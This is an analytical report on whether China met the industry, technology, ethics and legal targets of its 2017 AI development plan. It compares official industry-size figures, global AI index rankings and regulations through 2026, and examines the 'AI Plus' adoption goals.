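The speech target is the easiest to check. In a special issue for the ministry's annual work conference, the trade newspaper China Electronics News (2019) put the accuracy of the main platforms, including Baidu and iFlytek, above 97 per cent. That would beat the target a year early if the companies tested in conditions as varied as the ministry had in mind. Recognising a clear voice close to the microphone is much easier than recognising one across a noisy room. The newspaper also praised a Tsinghua University chip design as a thousand times more efficient than existing graphics processors, but that ratio cannot be compared with a target in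 operations per watt.

Meeting every target would not have shown that China had caught up with other countries. Apart from general phrases about reaching an advanced international level, the targets are fixed numbers, so a Chinese system could meet them all while foreign systems moved further ahead. It is plausible that China met the 2020 technical goal in speech technology, but unproven that it did so overall. In advanced chips, Science and Technology Daily's own series is strong evidence that China started well behind.

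### The size of the core industry

The plan's economic target for 2020 was a core AI industry of over 150 billion yuan. In September 2020 Wang Zhijun, a vice minister of industry and information technology, put it at 51 billion yuan at the end of 2019, according to a Xinhua story in China Daily, *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). By that figure, the industry would have had to almost triple within a year to meet the target.

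Four months later, Xinhua (2021) reported an estimate of 303.1 billion yuan for 2020, twice the target, from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the same industry ministry. The estimate covered "the AI industry", without the word "core". A later Xinhua story, carried by The Star as *China's AI industry scale exceeds US$40bil in 2020* (2021), gave CAICT's figure as 43.4 billion dollars, roughly the same estimate converted. Synced's *Shenzhen AI Industry Association White Paper* (2021) reported a slightly higher total from a Shenzhen trade body for what it called the "key AI industry".

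| Who counted | What they counted | Year | Billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vice minister Wang, in China Daily | Core AI industry | 2019 | 51 |
| CAICT, in Xinhua | AI industry | 2020 | 303.1 |
| Shenzhen association, in Synced | Key AI industry | 2020 | 325.1 |

CAICT, the ministry's own institute, reported growth of 15.1 per cent, which implies about 263 billion yuan for 2019. That is about five times the vice minister's figure for the same year, probably because the two defined the industry differently. If Wang's core industry also grew by 15.1 per cent, it reached only about 59 billion yuan in 2020, less than 40 per cent of the target.

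How the plan's drafters defined core AI is unclear. Ding assumed that they used something close to iiMedia's estimate, which would make the target tenfold growth in three years. He also noted that some government plans exclude smart vehicles, wearable devices and robots from core AI. The Shenzhen association counted 6,425 AI-related companies and classed 59 per cent of them as application companies, so its total may include much that those plans would call related industry. China clearly passed 150 billion yuan on the broad counts, but probably fell far short on the only one of the three that uses the plan's own label. Starting from CAICT's total, the industry needed to grow by less than 6 per cent a year to reach the next target of 400 billion yuan by 2025, compared with the 22 per cent a year that the plan's own figures imply.

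### The 2019 principles and the 2021 norms

Chinese debate about AI ethics began before the government produced any principles. Ding described a book from Tencent's research institute that called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI, although other Chinese AI leaders dismissed such talk. In June 2019 an expert committee linked to the science ministry published eight governance principles for "responsible AI". *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Supervision in China* (Liu, Yang and Gao, 2021) lists them as harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open cooperation, and agile governance.

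Under the principles, developers should steadily make their systems more transparent, explainable and reliable, and work towards making them auditable and traceable. The principle on agile governance also calls for continued research into the risks of more advanced AI. The fifth principle uses *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, so it has the same ambiguity as the plan.

The same committee issued a longer set of ethical norms in September 2021, with six general requirements and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. Developers are to improve the quality of their data, avoid bias and build in safety and transparency. The norms also explain "controllable" more concretely than the plan did, in the engineer's sense of control over a particular machine. People should be able to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction at any time and stop a system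 while it is running.

Neither document sets a penalty or gives a regulator power to enforce it. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that ethical norms lack the state's coercive power, and that existing Chinese policy leaned towards promoting industry. Their judgement carries some weight because one of them, Gao Wen, sat on the plan's strategic advisory committee, according to a list New America published in 2018. They wanted ethics, policy and law to work together, with ethics committees at several levels and opportunities for the public to give their views. But they warned that strict laws could discourage small companies, and suggested testing new products under relaxed rules where the risks were manageable.

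Voluntary principles were a weak check on the companies the ministry was promoting. By August 2019 the ministry had 15 open innovation platforms. DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019) explained that official support could mean access to public medical data for Tencent, to the judicial system for iFlytek and to surveillance systems for SenseTime, a computer-vision company. The companies also helped write the standards for sharing data. With that access and influence, they had much to gain from interpreting "respect for privacy" loosely.

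Technical standards, which might have given the principles more force, were at an early stage. In July 2020 five government bodies, including the science ministry, issued the *Guide to Building a National New Generation AI Standards System*. It called for preliminary research on more than 20 key standards by 2021, with ethics among the subjects, and for an initial standards system by 2023. The guide divides *anquan* and privacy standards into six groups, from data and algorithms to products such as smart door locks. It covers ethics in one sentence, which lists medicine, transport and emergency rescue among the main fields for study.

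The plan had called for the first ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas by 2020. The 2019 principles only just meet the requirement for norms, and the fuller 2021 text came nine months after the deadline. The regulations included trial rules for road tests of self-driving vehicles, a field where the plan had asked for early action. Three ministries had issued these rules in April 2018. China therefore met the goal, which was undemanding. Broader binding rules on algorithms came after the deadline, when the internet regulator's provisions on recommendation systems took effect in March 2022.

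## The 2025 goals and the approach to 2030, 2023 to 2026

### Many rules, no general law

The plan called for China to have a first system of AI laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025, and to be able to assess and control AI safety. After its 2022 provisions on recommendation systems, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, kept writing binding rules for one kind of product at a time, usually with other ministries.

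| Subject | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Let users turn off personal recommendations; file influential algorithms with the regulator |
| "Deep synthesis" (generated or altered faces, voices, video and text) | January 2023 | Check users' identities; label content that could mislead |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Use lawful training data; keep out banned content; assess and file services that could sway public opinion |
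| Labels for AI-generated content | September 2025 | Put a visible label on the content and a hidden one in the file's data |

The 2023 rules on generative AI come closest to the safety half of the goal. A company that offers the public a chatbot capable of swaying opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. The national standard that CSET translated lists 31 risks for developers to test for.

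All this arguably meets the goal, since the plan asked only for a first system, and China has binding rules, two sets of ethical norms and a procedure for assessment. The State Council (2025) seemed to regard the procedure as already in place, because "AI Plus", its August 2025 policy for spreading AI through the economy and society, told officials to "optimize" security assessment and filing. The industry ministry has since added measures on ethics review, which give the voluntary principles of 2019 and 2021 something closer to a process for applying them.

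The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, a Chinese research centre, also rated China highly, placing it second to the United States in its index of AI governance (*Report ranks nation second after US*, 2026). But a ranking against other countries can't show whether China did what it had planned.

The first argument against China having met the goal is that the goal called for "laws", and China reached the end of 2025 without a general AI law. The State Council had put a draft on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but the 2025 plan mentioned only "legislative work" on AI's healthy development. The rules in the table are ministry regulations, which rank below laws, and the ones on generative AI still have "interim" in their title. They also leave out much of what the 2017 plan listed for study, such as who is liable when an AI system causes harm and whether an AI system could be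 a "legal subject".

China still had no general AI law in July 2026. *我国人工智能相关产业今年增速将超30%* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026), a state television story that Science and Technology Daily's website reprinted on 7 July, quoted Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission. Wang promised to speed up work on an AI law, protect against data abuse, deepfakes and privacy leaks, and keep AI under human control. A Chinese bill normally needs three readings in a committee that meets about every two months, so passing a general law by December 2026 would have been unusually quick.

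Whether China can assess and control AI safety depends on whether *anquan* is taken to mean political security or safety in the engineer's sense. China probably can ensure political security, since the regulator can keep a chatbot off the market until it stops producing forbidden content. There is little evidence that it can ensure safety in the engineer's sense. The 2023 rules cover services offered to the public and exempt research and in-house use, so a company could train a powerful model and run it internally without any assessment under them. The rules also don't require companies to publish their test results. China seems to have met the legal half of the goal at the low level the plan set, and the safety half mainly for content.

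### How far behind the United States

The technical goal for 2025 was to make major breakthroughs in basic theory and bring some technologies and applications to a world-leading level. The fullest official comparison came in July 2026 from the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, which belongs to the science ministry and compiles a yearly Global AI Innovation Index with Peking University. A reporter from the ministry's own newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, covered it.

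The index scores 46 countries on 41 indicators in five areas: basic support, resources and environment, research, industry and applications, and international cooperation. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (Liu Yin, 2026) reported that the United States came first with 78.44 points and China second with 60.49. China ranked second in all five areas.

The article's headline put China and the United States together in the "first tier", the phrase Li Meng had used of China in 2017. This grouping was generous, since China was almost midway between the other two countries in the top three, 17.95 points behind the United States and 20.5 ahead of third place. But the article's first paragraph did describe the American lead as large and give the scores. *Chinese report unveils new global AI development trends* (2026), an English story from the state news agency Xinhua, left out both the scores and the ranking.

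The paper emphasised that the gap was closing:

| Year measured | American lead, in points |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 22.02 |
| 2024 | 19.96 |
| 2025 | 17.95 |

The lead shrank by about two points a year. At that pace, China would still be almost eight points behind in 2030, the plan's target year for leading the world overall, and would draw level around 2034. Three years of data are a weak basis for a forecast, and a composite score depends on how its compilers weight the parts. Still, the index comes from the plan's lead ministry, and its trend is too slow to meet the plan's final goal. Liu Yin did not make this comparison or mention the 2017 plan.

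The institute's officials presented China's strengths and weaknesses separately. Huang Qi, its Party secretary, listed the strengths. Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in downloads and in the number of new models built on them, and China had shipped 88.7 per cent of the world's humanoid robots in 2025. The leading Chinese models also cost about a quarter of the American price per token, the small unit of text by which companies bill.

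Huang's claim about efficiency deserves less weight. The institute divided each model's score on an intelligence index by the computing power used to train it, and found leading Chinese models 30.4 per cent more efficient on average than leading American ones. But extra computing power usually brings smaller and smaller gains in ability, so a developer with fewer chips will tend to do well on this ratio even if its methods are no better.

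Li Xiuquan, who runs one of the institute's research centres, said China still fell short in original basic innovation and high-performance computing, had fewer highly cited papers at the top conferences, and was falling further behind in venture capital. The 2017 plan had already listed the first two weaknesses. According to the article, the United States led in programming, mathematical reasoning and agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), while China did especially well in generating video.

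A comparison from outside China makes the race look much closer. The AI Index, an independent yearly survey at Stanford University, found that the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). In May 2023 the gap had been between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), in the business magazine Fortune, reports much the same. The gap has clearly shrunk a lot, but it would be wrong to subtract the new figure from the older ones, because it is a percentage and they are in percentage points, so they may not be on the same scale.

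The two results can both be right because they measure different things. The Stanford figure compares what the best models can do, while the Chinese index also counts a country's resources. The Next Web reported, for example, that private investment in AI was 285.9 billion dollars in the United States and 12.4 billion in China. Building good models with much less money is an achievement for Chinese companies. But more money and chips may let American companies pull away again, and the field changes within months, so a figure published in April 2026 was already out of date by December.

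Patents show how much the choice of measure matters. The Next Web put China's share of the world's AI patent filings at 69.7 per cent. In April the English edition of Science and Technology Daily covered a separate index of AI companies, which a Chinese think tank had based largely on patents. *Global AI Enterprise Technology Innovation Index Report 2026 Unveiled* (Liu and Li, 2026) reported that the index showed "Sino-US dual-core leadership". But a country can have a strong patent record and few major original results, as the 2017 plan's assessment of China showed.

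China aimed to lead in only some technologies and applications by 2025, and it can reasonably point to open models, humanoid robots and perhaps video generation, though shipping the most robots is better evidence of manufacturing skill than of the best technology. The goal of major breakthroughs in basic theory looks unmet. The main evidence is that a researcher at the science ministry's own institute still counted original innovation among China's shortcomings.

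### A trillion yuan of what?

In the July story on the paper's website, Wang Ruomeng also said that China's "AI-related" industry had passed 1 trillion yuan in 2025 and would probably grow by more than 30 per cent in 2026. Whether that figure meets the plan's 2025 target depends on which industries it covers. If it covers the core industry, it is at least two and a half times the 2025 target of 400 billion yuan and reaches the 2030 target five years early. If it covers related industries, it is only about a fifth of the 5 trillion yuan that the plan wanted by 2025.

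The industry ministry's figures make the second reading very unlikely. At a government briefing on 19 October, Wei Wei, head of the ministry's science and technology department, said the *core* industry exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 (Tian, 2026, *工信部：2025年我国人工智能核心产业规模超1.2万亿元*, Guangming Online). The second reading would make related industries smaller than the core, whereas the plan expected them to be more than twelve times its size. The two officials were therefore probably describing roughly the same industry, one of them in rounder numbers.

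In November Yao Jia, Wei Wei's deputy, added an estimate for the first half of 2026, which appeared in CCTV News's *今年上半年 我国人工智能核心产业规模预计超7500亿元* (2026).

| Official | Measure | Period | Billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Ruomeng, planning commission | "AI-related" industry | 2025 | Over 1,000 |
| Wei Wei, industry ministry | Core industry | 2025 | Over 1,200 |
| Yao Jia, industry ministry | Core industry | First half of 2026 | Over 750 (expected) |

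Yao Jia's estimate helps clarify what "scale" means, which the drafters left open. The half-year total is a little over half of the previous year's, so it must measure something that builds up over the year, like revenue or output, and not the companies' market value. If the second half of 2026 only equals the first, the year's total will be about 1.5 trillion yuan, 25 per cent more than in 2025, so growth would have to pick up a little to reach 30 per cent.

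It is less clear what the ministry now counts as core. In 2020 one of its vice ministers put the core industry at 51 billion yuan for 2019. Reaching 1.2 trillion six years later would take growth of about 69 per cent a year. Starting from CAICT's broader total of 303.1 billion yuan for 2020, it would take about 32 per cent, which is close to what officials now forecast. The ministry's count of core companies, over 6,600, is also hardly more than the 6,425 "AI-related" companies that the Shenzhen association had counted by early 2021. The ministry most likely now uses "core" for something like the broader count.

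That could change whether China met the 2025 target. In 2019 the narrow figure was about a fifth of the broad one. If the share was the same in 2025, the narrow core industry came to roughly 230 billion yuan, short of the 400 billion target. The share has probably risen, because the boom in generative AI from late 2022 brought money to model and chip companies, which any definition would include. China missed the target only if two-thirds of the official total falls outside what the drafters meant by core.

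China has met the 2025 target for the core industry by the government's current definition, and probably by most reasonable ones. By the official count it has also passed the 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan, but only by a fifth, and a slightly stricter definition would put it below the target. None of the three officials gave a figure for related industries as the plan used the term, so it is unclear whether China has met the 5 trillion yuan target for them.

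On 2 December, Science and Technology Daily's website again reprinted a state television report, this time with the figure for the core AI industry. CCTV.com's *我国人工智能核心产业规模超1.2万亿元* (2026) linked the industry's size to a government programme for AI in manufacturing. But the programme dates from the end of 2025, and 1.2 trillion yuan was the ministry's total for that year, so the programme can have contributed very little. The report also said that the ministry would keep working on high-end chips and underlying algorithms, two of the weaknesses named in the 2017 plan.

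### "AI Plus" and the move to adoption rates

While officials were still producing figures that could be held up against the 2017 targets, the State Council had already moved on to a different kind of target. The "AI Plus" policy covers science, industry, consumption, daily life, government and international cooperation. In CSET's translation, its three steps are:

| Year | Main goal |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Over 70 per cent "penetration" of new smart devices and AI agents; AI deeply integrated into six fields |
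| 2030 | Over 90 per cent adoption of the same devices and agents; the "intelligent economy" a major source of growth |
| 2035 | China fully in a new stage of intelligent economy and society |

These steps contain no yuan targets and no requirement to lead the world in technology. In 2017 the measures of success were the size of China's AI industry and how its technology compared with other countries', whereas "AI Plus" is mainly measured by how widely people and organisations in China use AI. This helps Beijing because a country can reach 90 per cent adoption with cheap, slightly weaker models, whatever American companies do. It also suits Chinese companies' strengths, since low prices and open models make adoption easier.

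But the new targets are no better defined than the old ones. The policy doesn't specify whether 70 per cent refers to people, companies, devices in use or devices sold. This matters because official figures vary widely with what is measured. In July 2026 Wang Ruomeng put the overall penetration of AI in key industries above 80 per cent, while in October Wei Wei put the adoption rate among larger manufacturers at just over 30 per cent. The two figures cover different groups of companies and perhaps use different definitions of AI use, but a government that can choose between them can easily announce that it has met its target.

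Devices may be easier to count. Wang Ruomeng expected AI phones and computers to outsell ordinary ones for the first time in 2026, which would put them above half of sales a year before the 70 per cent deadline. The industry ministry has published standards that grade seven kinds of product by how intelligent they are, which at least gives "smart" a testable meaning. Tian reported that over a hundred products had reached the level at which a device can understand what the user wants and offer help unprompted. But old phones stay in use for years, so a target based on devices in use would be much harder to reach than one based on sales.

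The 2017 plan had dated goals for law and safety. "AI Plus" covers both near the end, among the supporting measures. The State Council asked for better laws, ethical codes and assessments, and for protection against risks in models, data and infrastructure, but it set no deadline for this work, and none of the policy's three dated steps includes a goal for law or safety.

### The 2017 plan in official commentary

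Although the core figure passed a 2030 target five years early, neither Wei Wei nor Yao Jia is reported to have compared it with the plan's targets. The opening section of "AI Plus", which sets out its goals, does not mention the 2017 plan either.

Xinhua did mention the 2017 plan on 15 July 2026, in a retrospective on China's approach to AI ahead of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It placed the plan in a short list of milestones, between the 2016 and 2021 five-year plans, and ended the list with "AI Plus". Xinhua then cited chips, robots, driverless vehicles and a quantum computer as signs of progress, but did not mention the three-step goals or say whether China had met them.

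Officials may be reticent simply because they prefer to talk about the current policy. They may also remember the trouble that Made in China 2025 caused abroad, or see that boasting about the core industry would invite questions about the 5 trillion yuan. The official statements don't show which explanation is right, though the first is the most ordinary.

The 2017 plan's ideas have lasted better than its numerical targets. On 17 July, the planning commission and other departments published an action plan for international cooperation on AI at the Shanghai conference. Science and Technology Daily's own journalist, Liu Yuanyuan, described its eight actions in order: data, computing power, open-source software, applications, training, standards, safety and ethics. The article gave no deadlines, budgets or outside opinion. Under safety, governments are to share information about cyber threats,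 work together in emergencies and prevent the misuse of AI. Under ethics, AI should be transparent, respect privacy and be "controllable", a word used throughout the 2017 plan.

Science and Technology Daily's account omits "robot alienation", one of the plan's topics for international study. The safety action Liu Yuanyuan described is about people who misuse AI, although companies were by then selling agents that act on their own.
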